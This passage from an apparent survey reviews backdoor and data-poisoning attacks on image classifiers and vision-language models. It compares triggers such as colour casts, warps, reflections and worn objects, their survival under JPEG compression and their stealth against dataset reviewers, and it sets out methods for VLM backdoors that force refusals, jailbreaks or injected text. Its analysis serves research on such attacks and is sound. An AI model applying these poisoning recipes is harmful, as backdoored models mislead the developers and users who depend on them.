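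A reviewer would find the images in these poisons much less suspicious than the text. Reflections on a windscreen are common, but a funny story doesn't belong in an answer about traffic. The poisons are therefore mislabelled, even though the text ends with the correct answer.

Inputs similar to the exact trigger also activated the backdoor. A model trained on reflections in the front camera responded to 43.1% of reflections in that camera and 37.3% of those in the back camera. Models trained on bicycles often responded to motorbikes too. This makes the attack easier to carry out in the real world, but a real reflection could also set off the backdoor by accident. The developer might then learn that the car's model was producing funny stories before the attacker had used the trigger.

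### How the kinds compare

People usually don't notice a slight warp, because it adds nothing to the picture and barely moves the outlines. They notice it mainly on shapes they know exactly. In the study by Nguyen and Tran, one of the warped road signs that participants caught most often had a circle that wasn't quite round, and another had a slightly curved edge. Such signs exist on real roads but are rare in the study's dataset.

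Unless a reflection is very faint, it adds shapes that a reviewer can see, and the reviewer has to attribute those shapes to glass to accept the picture. Nguyen and Tran call reflection triggers unnatural and easy to spot, and their participants caught them much more often than warps. But those participants had learned beforehand how each attack worked, so they were less willing to accept a reflection as natural than someone who had never heard of Refool.

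Reviewers may overlook a weak colour cast and blame a stronger one on the light or the camera. A cast can be stronger without raising suspicion in a picture of an abstract mural than in one with a face or a white shirt, because reviewers know what colour those should be. Filters are similar, except that a reviewer may recognise the edit and still think it harmless.

The papers' claims about which attack looks most natural deserve some caution, because each team is comparing its own attack with its rivals. Liu, Ma and colleagues support their claim of stealth with pixel distances from the original images, which cannot show whether a reviewer would take the added reflection for a real one. Jiang and colleagues judge from example pictures that their colour shift looks more natural than reflections, blended patterns and filters, but they don't claim that it looks more natural than warps. The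 comparisons often use thumbnails 32 pixels wide, in which a reviewer could hardly make out a reflected person.

Triggers also differ in how visible they are across a batch. A uniform colour shift changes every poisoned image in the same way, so a page of thumbnails may look strangely tinted even if each picture is acceptable on its own. A shared warp is much harder to see on such a page because it bends different outlines in different pictures.

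### What survives compression and resizing

Websites and apps compress and resize uploaded pictures, and a trigger is useless if this destroys it. Jiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with several triggers, then either shrank each test picture by two pixels and filled the gap with black, or saved it as a medium-quality JPEG. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Unprocessed | Shrunk and padded | JPEG |
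|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Photo filter | 99.1% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 92.5% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.1% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Faintly blended picture | 96.0% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Faint pattern with a small L2 norm | 99.9% | 12.2% | 9.2% |

The success of the colour shift has a simple mathematical explanation. Shrinking or blurring a picture replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights wⱼ that add up to 1. If the same vector t has been added to every pixel, then

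Σ wⱼ × (pⱼ + t) = Σ wⱼ × pⱼ + t

The averaging leaves t exactly as it was. A faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels has no such protection, because the light and dark parts cancel out. (The equation holds exactly only if the software averages in the colour space in which the attacker added t.)

JPEG compression favours uniform shifts for a related reason. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as an average plus a set of finer and finer patterns. To save space, it rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of some step q:

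stored strength = q × round(c / q)

JPEG's quantisation steps are generally larger for finer patterns. In an otherwise smooth block, a pattern weaker than half its step (q/2) disappears completely. A uniform shift changes only the block's average, which JPEG stores quite precisely. A warp is more fragile because it leaves only small changes along the outlines, and these belong to the finer patterns.

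Recoloured adversarial examples show a similar advantage. After JPEG compression, between 38% and 52% of Bhattad and colleagues' cAdv pictures still fooled the classifier, compared with 12% to 13% for two kinds of faint noise and 18% for stAdv's warps. Bhattad and colleagues attribute this to the large, smooth colour changes. Fewer pictures fooled the classifier after compression when the attack kept more of the original colours, so making the colours more believable may weaken the attack.

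However, changing the whole picture doesn't always protect a trigger from JPEG compression. The photo filter also altered every pixel, yet it lost three quarters of its success. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to their search for an effective shift. But their score doesn't measure resistance to compression, so the search could only have helped indirectly, perhaps by finding a trigger that the model learned more firmly. The filter may also have changed contrast or fine detail, which JPEG preserves less well than averages. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation either, since 31% to 36% of the tAdv pictures survived compression despite their finely detailed textures.

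The results for warps conflict more sharply. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the backdoor still worked on 96% of them. Jiang and colleagues found that JPEG compression reduced the backdoor's success rate to 13.1%. Picture size may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues compressed thumbnails 32 pixels wide, in which each JPEG block covers a sixteenth of the picture. A phone takes a much larger photograph, and shrinking it to thumbnail size averages out much of the damage.

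Wang and colleagues printed test pictures and photographed the prints. WaNet succeeded on 76.2% of the dog photographs and 20.0% of the food photographs. The dog result means little, because that model recognised only a third of the clean dog pictures after they were printed and photographed, and it may simply have given the target answer to most blurry pictures.

In all of these backdoor tests, the researchers degraded only the images they showed to the trained model. A website that compresses uploads would also degrade the poisoned images before training. The model might then learn the compressed version of the trigger and recognise it later, or compression might leave no trigger to learn. Compression should make little difference to a uniform colour shift.

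## Ordinary objects and unedited photographs as triggers

A *semantic trigger* is something in a picture that has a meaning people recognise, such as a flower, a pair of sunglasses or a striped wall. Colour casts, warps and reflections instead change how the whole picture looks. An attacker can search for existing photographs that contain the trigger, take new ones, or add the object with software. Researchers have studied semantic backdoors less than other kinds, according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026).

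### Photographs that already contain the trigger

An attacker has the least to alter when the trigger already appears in the data. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) define a semantic backdoor as one that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer on unmodified inputs. They looked through CIFAR-10 for unusual cars and found 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes, and 12 of cars in front of a vertically striped wall. For each feature, they set aside three pictures for testing and trained a model to label the rest "bird".

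They did not rely on poisoned data alone. In *federated learning*, participants train copies of a shared model on their own private data, and a server combines the changes they send back. With 100 participants, the server in this experiment computed

new model = old model + (1/100) × (sum of the changes sent in)

One participant's poisoning normally has little effect, so the attacker multiplied their change to the shared model by 100. After a single such submission, the model classified almost all the test cars as birds, whereas ordinary poisoning in a single round failed. Over repeated rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%.

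The experiment shows that a model can learn a natural feature from about 20 photographs, although the test pictures were only rotated and cropped versions of three originals. It provides little evidence about reviewers, because the server in federated learning never receives anyone's pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also added random noise to the training photographs to help the model generalise.

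The striped wall made a more durable backdoor than the green cars. The researchers suspect that the other participants' data contained pictures more like the green cars, so honest training overwrote that backdoor. If so, a semantic trigger, like a colour cast, has to be rare in the clean data. An airline's colours can also serve as a trigger. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) includes a backdoor in which pictures of Southwest aeroplanes are labelled "truck".

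When an attacker relabels a photograph without editing it, as in the earlier example of a table labelled "chair", the poisoned image is identical to the original, so every norm of the change is zero. Even a budget that forbids changing any pixel would allow this poison. The change is also zero when the striped car triggers the backdoor, because the model receives the photograph as the camera recorded it.

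### Searching public collections

An attacker doesn't need to find such photographs by eye. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues automated the search in ImageNet and in Open Images, a collection in which each picture has labels for all the objects it contains. Their program treats a collection as a network. Each kind of object is a point, and the line between objects i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, the number of pictures that show both. A useful trigger appears often and with many different things, so it lies near the centre of the network. One simple measure of this adds up the weights of an object's lines:

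centrality(i) = Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over all other objects j

The program then chooses classes that appear with the trigger but seldom with each other. Otherwise, a picture could contain both a guitar and an umbrella, and the model might connect the false label with the wrong object.

The search found many candidates. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence appears with tigers, cougars, pickup trucks and baseball players, and a doormat with loafers, beagles and guinea pigs. In Open Images, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. People take photographs like these, so a reviewer would have no reason to be suspicious of a beagle on a doormat.

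The backdoors were weaker than most colour-based ones. With three triggers from Open Images and a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean pictures was 72%, compared with 79% for an unpoisoned model. Without the step that keeps the classes apart, the success rate fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%. *ConSeg* (2025) attributes the low success of natural triggers to their weaker signal. That seems plausible for jeans, which vary in colour and may fill half the picture or only a small corner, but some everyday objects make very strong triggers.

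### Everyday objects on real faces

Several of the same researchers had earlier taken their own photographs to use as poisons. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore nothing unusual in 535 of the pictures, and in the rest they wore one of seven items that anyone can buy.

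The researchers labeled the poisoned images with one target person's name and trained three kinds of face-recognition network at a poisoning rate of 25%. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over all ten possible targets. A model without a backdoor would score about 10% by this measure.

| Item | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
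| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The earrings were the least successful trigger on two of the three networks. They also reduced ordinary accuracy the most, to 63% on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues attributed the earrings' low success rate to their position off the face, because they found that the networks relied most on the middle of the face. Size does not explain the result, since the tattoos were about as small. To test the effect of position, they moved the items with editing software. Earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered its rate from 98% to 72%.

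Earrings are probably the item a reviewer would question least, but they work poorly as triggers. Coloured dots or a strip of tape on someone's cheek work well, but a reviewer would want an explanation for them. Sunglasses and bandanas are effective and common, though even they would look out of place among passport photographs.

An attacker with less access can still succeed. In another test, the researchers added pictures of their ten volunteers to a collection covering 65 public figures and chose one of the public figures as the target. The attacker could supply pictures only of the volunteers, and a quarter of those pictures were poisons. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 98% with the bandana and 85% with the dots, but only 68% with the tape.

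The attacker may not need to take photographs. Models trained on faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to people wearing real ones about as often as to edited pictures.

### Objects added by generative editing

Older digital triggers were often pasted-on cut-outs, which tend to look wrong because their lighting, angle and size don't suit the scene. Wang and colleagues use generative software to add the object instead. They call their trigger VSSC, after four properties:

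- *visible*, so that blurring and compression don't destroy it;
- *semantic*, so that a real object can stand in for it;
- *sample-specific*, meaning that its shape, size and position differ from picture to picture;
- *compatible*, meaning that it suits the rest of the picture.

The attacker first asks a language model which common objects would look natural with the classes in the dataset. An image editor adds each candidate to a few test pictures, and a vision-language model checks that the object is there and fits the background. The attacker drops any candidate that fails in more than half of the pictures, then uses the same editor and checker to make the poisons, retrying or discarding images that fail the check. Each poison gets the target label, so a picture of another breed with a red flower is labeled "Maltese dog".

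Wang and colleagues tested red flowers and harnesses on pictures of 15 dog breeds, and nuts and strawberries on pictures of 11 kinds of food. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the best result was 97.2% for both datasets, with the flower and the nuts. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than two percentage points. They then photographed real scenes containing the objects, 100 for each trigger. These are the success rates for one of their two networks:

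| Trigger | Edited pictures, 5% poisoned | Real objects, 5% poisoned | Real objects, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | 95.7% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness | 89.7% | 61% | 83% |
| Nuts | 93.9% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry | 91.2% | 62% | 83% |

The attack succeeds about a third less often when a real flower replaces a generated one, presumably because the model has learned how flowers look when this particular software draws them. More advanced editing tools gave better results with real objects, which supports that explanation. The sunglasses in the face study showed no such drop, perhaps because sunglasses look much alike.

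Printing the edited pictures and photographing the prints is a milder test, since the camera captures the generated flower. The flower succeeded on 97.6% of dog prints and the nuts on 93.3% of food prints, while a chequered patch succeeded on 0% and 6.7%. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/42 for dogs and 1/30 for food, so it probably used only 42 and 30 prints.

Real objects worked better as triggers in some other tasks. A real lemon made an object detector trained with 10% poisons miss 97.9% of the objects in view, though it made the detector give the attacker's chosen label to only 69.7% of them. In face verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, attacks using a real bandana succeeded 91.6% of the time with 1% of the training pictures poisoned.

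Editing quality matters to the attacker as well as the reviewer. The software rarely added a convincing food bag to a dog picture. When the researchers aimed for a 10% poisoning rate with that trigger, only 0.91% of the pictures passed the automatic check. In an inspection test, people could hardly tell edited dog harnesses from real ones, but the harness is a favourable case.

No single object looks natural in every picture, so an attacker who wants one trigger for a very mixed dataset has to accept some odd images. Wang and colleagues showed this with a dataset of animals and vehicles. A red flower was an effective trigger in all the classes, but it looked unrealistic on some vehicles, since cars and lorries rarely appear with red flowers. The attacker can instead choose an object that suits only some classes, such as a collar, and poison only the animals, but the backdoor then works mainly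 on animals.

Newer attacks also use ordinary objects as triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an editing model to add black sunglasses to people in existing photographs, so that the glasses are part of the scene rather than an overlay. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger against object detectors. The attacker captures the mug from several viewpoints and inserts it at many positions and sizes, so that the backdoor works wherever the mug later appears.

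### A natural picture with the wrong name

Almost all of these poisons are mislabelled, which makes them more vulnerable to human inspection, according to *Checkerboard* (2026).

How much a reviewer sees of the problem depends on the poisoning rate r and the number of classes k. If the classes are equally large and all the poisons go into one of them, the poisoned share of that class is

share = r × k / (r × k + 1 − r)

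The following estimates use the rates and class numbers from the experiments above.

| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Classes | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects worn by volunteers | 25% | 10 | 77% |
| Unedited photographs, relabelled | 20% | 10 | 71% |
| Flowers edited into dog pictures | 5% | 15 | 44% |
| Glasses and bandanas in face verification | 1% | 10,575 | 99% |

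The attack in the last row has the lowest poisoning rate but leaves the most suspicious folder. It adds about 5,000 pictures of other people in bandanas to one person's set, in a collection that has about 47 pictures per person.

Some wrong labels are harder to recognise than others. A reviewer who doesn't know dogs may accept a small white terrier labelled as a Maltese, but will not accept a motorcycle labelled as a guitar. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, exploit this by attacking software that sorts pictures of faces into "real" and "fake", a distinction that people can hardly check. Their poisons are computer-generated faces that have an unusual feature, such as a very broad smile, and are falsely labelled "real".

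To identify unusual smiles, they divided the area of the mouth by the area of the face. This ratio was mostly below 0.025 in the original pictures, so they generated faces with larger values. They also added similar generated faces without the trigger, labelled "fake", which forced the model to learn the smile and not some general trace of the generator. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with less than 3% of the data poisoned.

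A reviewer would see a cheerful person labelled "real" and could tell the label was wrong only by recognising the face as computer-generated. People are poor at this, so many of the poisons would count as clean-label by Turner and colleagues' definition, even though every label is false.

### Natural objects with correct labels

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks with semantic triggers as often label-consistent and highly stealthy. The attacks above don't support this description, and one of the survey's examples, by Turner and colleagues, used an abstract pattern in the corner of the image as its trigger.

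Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested whether a backdoor attack would work with correctly labelled pictures. They argue that data inspectors can easily remove mislabelled pictures, especially when the pictures share a visible object such as sunglasses. A reviewer who finds one person in sunglasses under the wrong name can then check the other pictures that contain sunglasses.

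Their attacker has a narrower aim than the others and wants the system to recognise one particular employee as the chief executive when that employee wears sunglasses. The simplest clean-label attack would add genuine, correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive in sunglasses to the training data. Each photograph would pass both the picture test and the text test.

Dao and colleagues tried this with photographs of ten volunteers. The second column of the table gives the success rates for five pairs of people when a tenth of the target's pictures were poisons. The other columns give results for an attack that adds faint noise, instead of sunglasses, to the target's pictures.

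| Pair | Genuine photographs with sunglasses | Noise of up to 8/255 | Noise of up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| C | 0% | 48.9% | 98.6% |
| D | 0% | 21.8% | 98.3% |
| E | 0% | 51.4% | 97.8% |

The genuine photographs failed completely for four of the five pairs, probably for the same reason that the corner pattern failed in Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled pictures. A model that already recognises the target's face can label the photographs correctly without learning the sunglasses. Khaddaj and colleagues got a model to associate hats with cats without changing any labels, but making a model more likely to answer "cat" is easier than making it mistake one person for another.

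Pair A is the exception, and it should worry developers more than the average does. Even without poisons, the model mistook the first person, when wearing sunglasses, for the second 26.2% of the time. Dao and colleagues think this is because the second person wore similar-looking glasses in some of the ordinary pictures. Removing the pictures that most resembled the trigger drastically cut the success rate. An attacker who can choose the target could look for such a coincidence and strengthen it with unedited, correctly labeled photographs.

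For the other pairs, the attacker needs the noise. Training moves the model's parameters in a direction that depends on the training pictures. Call the direction that the poisons produce g₁, and the direction that would teach the model to give the target's name to the employee in sunglasses g₂. The attack adjusts the noise to make this quantity as small as possible:

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖)

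It is zero when both directions are the same. The correctly labelled poisons then teach the model about sunglasses without showing any. But the attack again uses norm-bounded changes, and the larger budget leaves clearly visible artefacts. For another pair, smoother noise raised the success rate from 51.9% to 97.8% and the PSNR from 29.8 to 36.9. The method worked much less well on animals. A tennis ball next to a cat made the model predict the chosen other animal at most 36.3% of the time.

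This evidence suggests that an attacker can usually use a plainly visible everyday object as the trigger or keep the label correct, but not both. The attacker can avoid this problem if the label is hard to check or the target happens to suit the attack.

### Triggers that go off by accident

When the trigger is an ordinary object, it can appear without the attacker's help and cause strange mistakes that could make the developer suspicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two options for the attacker. One is to pick a naturally occurring feature, such as a car colour, so that the backdoor activates wherever the feature appears, without further effort. The other is to pick something only the attacker has, such as a special hat, and decide when to use it.

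In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues rejected triggers such as hands and eyes because they appear in pictures too often by accident. The attack on lane-detection software in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses rarer triggers, traffic cones and mud. Only 129 clean pictures contained shapes like the cones, and none contained anything like the mud. The paper still calls some false alarms inevitable once people use a model in the open world.

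Dao and colleagues measured how often the backdoor in their clean-label attack was set off unintentionally. Similar-looking objects set it off 50.8% of the time when the trigger was a fake beard and 0.7% of the time when it was sunglasses. The real triggers also worked in 12.5% to 13.9% of pictures of people who were not supposed to benefit. A change to the attack reduced that rate to between 2.5% and 3.9%, but had little effect on how often look-alike beards set off the backdoor.

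Combining objects is another remedy. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* describes *composite* backdoors, which activate only when two particular objects appear together. If each object appears independently in one picture in a hundred, both appear in only one in ten thousand. The smile used by Han and colleagues has a different advantage. When a real person smiles broadly, the backdoor makes the software answer "real", which is correct, so nobody notices the backdoor.

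### Can people simply remove the trigger?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, object that visible triggers are impractical whatever happens during training. An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign has to put up a sticker before the car arrives. Someone may notice the sticker and remove it before then, and it may help investigators trace the attack. *FRBAT* makes the same point about traffic cones, reflective tape and mud on the road.

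The objection is strong for the paper's main example, a picture of a bomb in the middle of a road sign, which people are likely to remove. It is weaker for mud, which people often see on roads and seldom clean up. The paper doesn't report how often or how quickly people remove any of these things.

The risk that someone will remove the trigger hardly applies to objects that people wear or carry. An attacker can put on sunglasses a second before facing the camera, though a guard may ask them to take the sunglasses off. The risk doesn't apply at all to a naturally occurring feature such as a racing stripe, because the attacker hasn't added anything that someone could remove.

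Wu and colleagues instead propose painting the sign with fluorescent ink that is invisible in ordinary light, then making it glow with a handheld ultraviolet lamp at the moment of the attack. In daylight this succeeded at least 90% of the time from one or two metres away, but from three metres the pattern was no longer clearly visible. An attacker standing that close to a road sign with a 120-watt lamp as a car approaches would arguably be more conspicuous than a sticker.

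The training pictures would not look ordinary either, because they show traffic signs with a faint, bright-green, four-sided patch and the wrong label. Wu and colleagues have made the trigger harder to find on the street, but a dataset reviewer could reject the poison because of either the patch or the label. A passer-by who takes down a sticker prevents one attack, but the backdoor stays in the model and the attacker can put up another sticker.

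## Plausible image-and-text pairs in vision-language training

A reviewer can check a one-word image label at a glance, but checking a full-sentence description takes longer and is less conclusive. For example, a description of a hotel room photograph can be slanted ("bright and spotless"), incomplete (no mention of the damp patch on the ceiling) or false (calling a lake the sea) and still read like any other description. A reviewer who compares it with the picture might notice the lake, but would have little reason to reject the example for the praise or the omission, because honest descriptions can also be flattering or incomplete.

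Visual instruction tuning complicates the check further because a question can assume something the picture doesn't show, and an answer can be true of the picture without answering the question.

It helps to separate three kinds of poisoned pair:

- In a *contradictory pair*, the text doesn't match the picture, like a caption about dogs under a photograph of people.
- In an *embellished pair*, the text fits the picture but adds something unwanted, such as an advertisement or a link.
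- In a *jointly false pair*, the attacker has edited the picture and written text to agree with it, so the two match each other but not the facts.

A reviewer can catch a contradictory pair by comparing the text with the image. An embellished pair passes that comparison, so to catch it the reviewer has to question why the extra words are there. Only someone who already knows the facts can reject a jointly false pair.

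### Five goals for an attacker

*BackdoorVLM*, the source of the refusal experiment in the opening section, compares twelve attacks across five goals, with about 1% of the data poisoned. The table shows attack success rates for two triggers: a special word in the instruction and the faint cartoon over the whole picture.

| Goal | The poisoned answer | Word, LLaVA-1.5 | Cartoon, LLaVA-1.5 | Cartoon, Qwen2.5-VL |
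|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | A fixed refusal | 100% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | The correct answer plus the attacker's text | 100% | 93.5% | 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | Help with a harmful request | 99.7% | 95.4% | 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | A normal answer with one thing swapped for another | 73.0% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | A description of a different picture, chosen by the attacker | 98.4% | 93.8% | 72.2% |

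The trigger word worked about as well on Qwen2.5-VL as on LLaVA-1.5, so text triggers were much more reliable than the cartoon. Some poisons combined a word with an image trigger. In the simplest of these attacks, LLaVA-1.5 responded to the word alone about as often as to both together, and never to the image trigger alone. An attacker who writes the instructions may therefore have no reason to alter the images, and a reviewer who checks only the images would then miss the poison.

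Concept substitution had the lowest success rates of any goal with the word, but its poisons look the most like honest mistakes. A reviewer may attribute one wrong noun in a good description to carelessness, but will probably question a refusal or a description of a different picture. LLaVA-1.5 learned to add text to a correct answer more reliably than to change one thing in it, which favours embellished pairs.

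The benchmark provides little evidence about unsuspicious pictures. Its image triggers are a small patch, the cartoon, a wave pattern, a fixed picture that replaces the original, and Shadowcast's faint noise. None is an ordinary object in a scene, and the main experiments measure how well the attacks work but include no human judgments of the images.

### Questions that don't match the picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a mismatch between the image and the text as its trigger. In one example, a poisoned LLaVA model is given a photograph of a cat in a green tie. It outputs "green" when asked what colour tie the cat is wearing, but "Bomb" when asked about the dog's tie. The photograph alone doesn't trigger the attack, and neither does the word "dog" in a question about a picture of a dog.

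To make poisons for the BadSem attack, Zhong and colleagues started with questions that mention a colour or a common object. They then changed either the question, for example from a blue bus to a red one, or the picture, using software to recolour the object or replace it with another. Three vision-language models checked whether the picture showed what the question mentioned, and the researchers kept the pair if at least two answered no.

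Four models were fine-tuned on 5,000 clean examples plus 250 poisons. The attack success rate was at least 99.2% with changed questions and between 91.0% and 98.6% with changed pictures. With only 50 poisons, changed object names still worked 88.9% to 96.0% of the time on the two models tested.

These figures flatter the attack, because they count a picture as a success if *any* of the mismatches tried on it produces "Bomb". If a model falls for each mismatch with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

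1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.6 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 97%. Attempts on the same picture are unlikely to be independent, so the real inflation over the per-attempt rate is probably smaller. Zhong and colleagues also calculate the success rate per attempt, which rises as they add poisons.

The models learned a narrower trigger than any mismatch between image and text. A backdoor trained on colour mismatches rarely responded to object mismatches, and vice versa, with success rates between 1% and 21%.

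Users could set off this backdoor by accident. Zhong and colleagues give what they consider realistic examples: children who call a truck a car, colour-blind people, and blurry pictures in which a laptop looks like a tablet. But a model that answers "Bomb" to a child's question about a truck would soon attract the developer's attention. Some models also gave the backdoor answer when the text and picture matched. With 2% poisoning, this happened in at most 1.1% of cases for objects, but in up to 6.8% for colours.

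The attack is stealthy, they argue, because a person has to compare the picture with the text to notice a problem. This is a reasonable point about users, who may not notice their own mistakes, but it is much weaker for dataset reviewers, whose job is to make that comparison. A reviewer might forgive a question about a dog's tie under a photograph of a cat, because honest datasets contain such slips, but would be less likely to forgive the answer "Bomb". The main experiments don't include human judgments of either the edited pictures or the finished pairs, so their plausibility is only asserted.

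### True answers to a different question

Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, object that attacks with fixed answers are easy to detect. They adapted a program that deletes out-of-place words from a model's output, and it cut the success of two earlier attacks from 98.2% and 93.2% to below 3%. In their own attack, the model answers a hidden question instead of the user's:

f(x + τ, q) = f(x, q\*)

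Here f is the model, x is the picture, τ is the trigger, q is the user's question and q\* is the hidden question. In the main test, the hidden question is which colours are most prominent. If a user asks what sport people are playing, the model might answer "green and white". The answer is true of the picture and varies between pictures.

Tran and Nguyen choose hidden questions that make sense for at least 80% of pictures. A question about sport would not work, because most pictures contain none and the model would keep giving the same negative reply. The hidden question should also call for the kind of answer the user expects, such as a short phrase.

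The attacker in this scenario trains the model and then distributes it. One copy, the teacher, learns to answer the hidden question when the trigger is present. A second copy learns to give the teacher's answers no matter what the user asks. Half the fine-tuning examples are poisons. The trigger is norm-bounded noise that resembles the grain in a low-light photograph.

With BLIP, an older vision-language model, the attack succeeded 55.2% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 73.1% on another. With LLaVA, it succeeded 43.1% of the time on the second dataset. A simpler attack on BLIP, which used the same kind of answers but no teacher, reached 52.9% and 72.7%. Answering another question therefore seems to matter more than the elaborate training, and someone who can only supply data could do that. But half the examples were poisoned, so these results don't show that it would work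 with only 1% poisoned.

The text in poisons of this kind is true of the picture but still fails a careful review. For example, "green and white" is a useless answer to a question about sport. A reviewer who reads the question will notice this, but one who only checks the answer against the picture could miss it. Tran and Nguyen give a more worrying example, in which a driving model is asked for the closest object and names the second-closest. A reviewer would have to judge distances in a flat photograph to catch that error. However, they offer the example as an illustration, and their main experiments test stealth only against software.

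### Correct captions with something added

An attacker can also leave the photograph alone and add to its caption. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, used something that the photograph already shows, such as a dog, as the trigger. A small classifier gives each picture a score g for how strongly it shows a dog. If the score reaches a threshold α, the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the caption:

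- g < α: keep the caption
- g ≥ α: insert the phrase

They set α so that 1% of the examples become poisons. These are embellished pairs, because the photograph is genuine and the caption keeps its original words. The attack succeeds if the model later adds the phrase to its description of a new picture whose score is high enough.

It did so for 95.8% to 100% of such pictures on three captioning datasets with LLaVA, and for 83.0% to 100% with BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP. But Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, and they use that control to give the poisons extra weight:

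total loss = average loss on clean examples + γ × average loss on poisons

Because the formula averages the two groups separately, each poison counts γ × 99 times as much as a clean example when 1% of the data is poisoned. Even so, γ = 1 was too low for the attack to work on LLaVA. On the smallest of the three datasets, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with γ = 1, 33% with γ = 10, 67% with γ = 100, and 100% with γ = 1,000. A developer who trained on the same data in the normal way would not give the poisons this extra weight, so we can learn little from the high success rates about what an outsider could achieve by supplying poisoned data alone.

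In *BackdoorVLM*, a special word made LLaVA-1.5 add text every time without extra weight. The difference in results probably comes from the trigger. The special word is either present or absent, while the dog trigger is a matter of degree. A photograph just below the threshold has an ordinary caption even though it looks much like one just above it, so the clean examples partly teach the model to ignore the trigger.

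More poisons might make up for the missing weight. For one concept, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 2% increased the success rate for BLIP-2 from 16.7% to 60%, though the poisons still had extra weight in that test.

The photographs would not make reviewers suspicious, but the usual phrase, "bad model with backdoor injection", would give the poison away to anyone who read the caption. Shen and colleagues also tried a web address, which is closer to what a real attacker might want and less out of place in text from the web. With a dog as the trigger, the attack's success rate on BLIP-2 fell from 83% to 50%, while other concepts reached between 75% and 100%. These percentages come from small samples because few test pictures score above the threshold; Shen and colleagues give 30 out of 1,000 as an example.

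The researchers claim the attack is stealthy because the pictures are unedited. They also show that a program that cleans up images disables the other attacks' artificial triggers but not their own, a dog, which is still recognizable after cleaning. This is good evidence that the trigger is robust. But the suspicious part of the pair is the caption, and the main experiments don't test whether people would accept it.

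Shen and colleagues describe a second attack, which needs no poisoned pairs. The attacker removes every example that mentions cats, then trains the model while suppressing the internal features most closely linked to the word "cat". After training on the largest dataset, the model left out "cat" for 98.9% of the pictures where a clean model mentioned one, often writing "dog" instead. A reviewer of the training data could at most notice that it contains no cats.

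### Poisons that keep their captions

*CBV* goes further than an embellished pair by leaving the text unchanged. The attacker alters only the picture, so that a vision-language model represents it much like a picture containing the trigger. Shadowcast, described earlier, uses a similar method with politicians' faces, but its changes are norm-bounded noise. *CBV* argues that such noise can still show up as specks on plain backgrounds, so it drops the limit and redraws part of the picture with a *diffusion model*, which produces an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

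The attack has four stages:

1. Compute a faint pattern that makes CLIP match pictures less well with their captions. This pattern is the trigger, and it is the same for every picture.
2. Take a clean picture and use a classifier to find the region that matters most for recognising its content.
3. Add noise to the picture and let the diffusion model remove it. At each step, nudge the result towards a picture that carries the trigger, and towards that picture's description.
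4. Keep the redrawn content inside the chosen region and the original pixels everywhere else.

The nudge in the third stage adds two terms to the direction in which the diffusion model would normally go:

new direction = normal direction + a × (direction of greater similarity to the triggered picture) + b × (direction of greater similarity to its description)

Larger values of a and b make the poison more effective up to a point, but they also distort the picture. If M is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside, x is the original and x̂ the redrawn version, the last stage gives

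poison = (1 − M) × x + M × x̂

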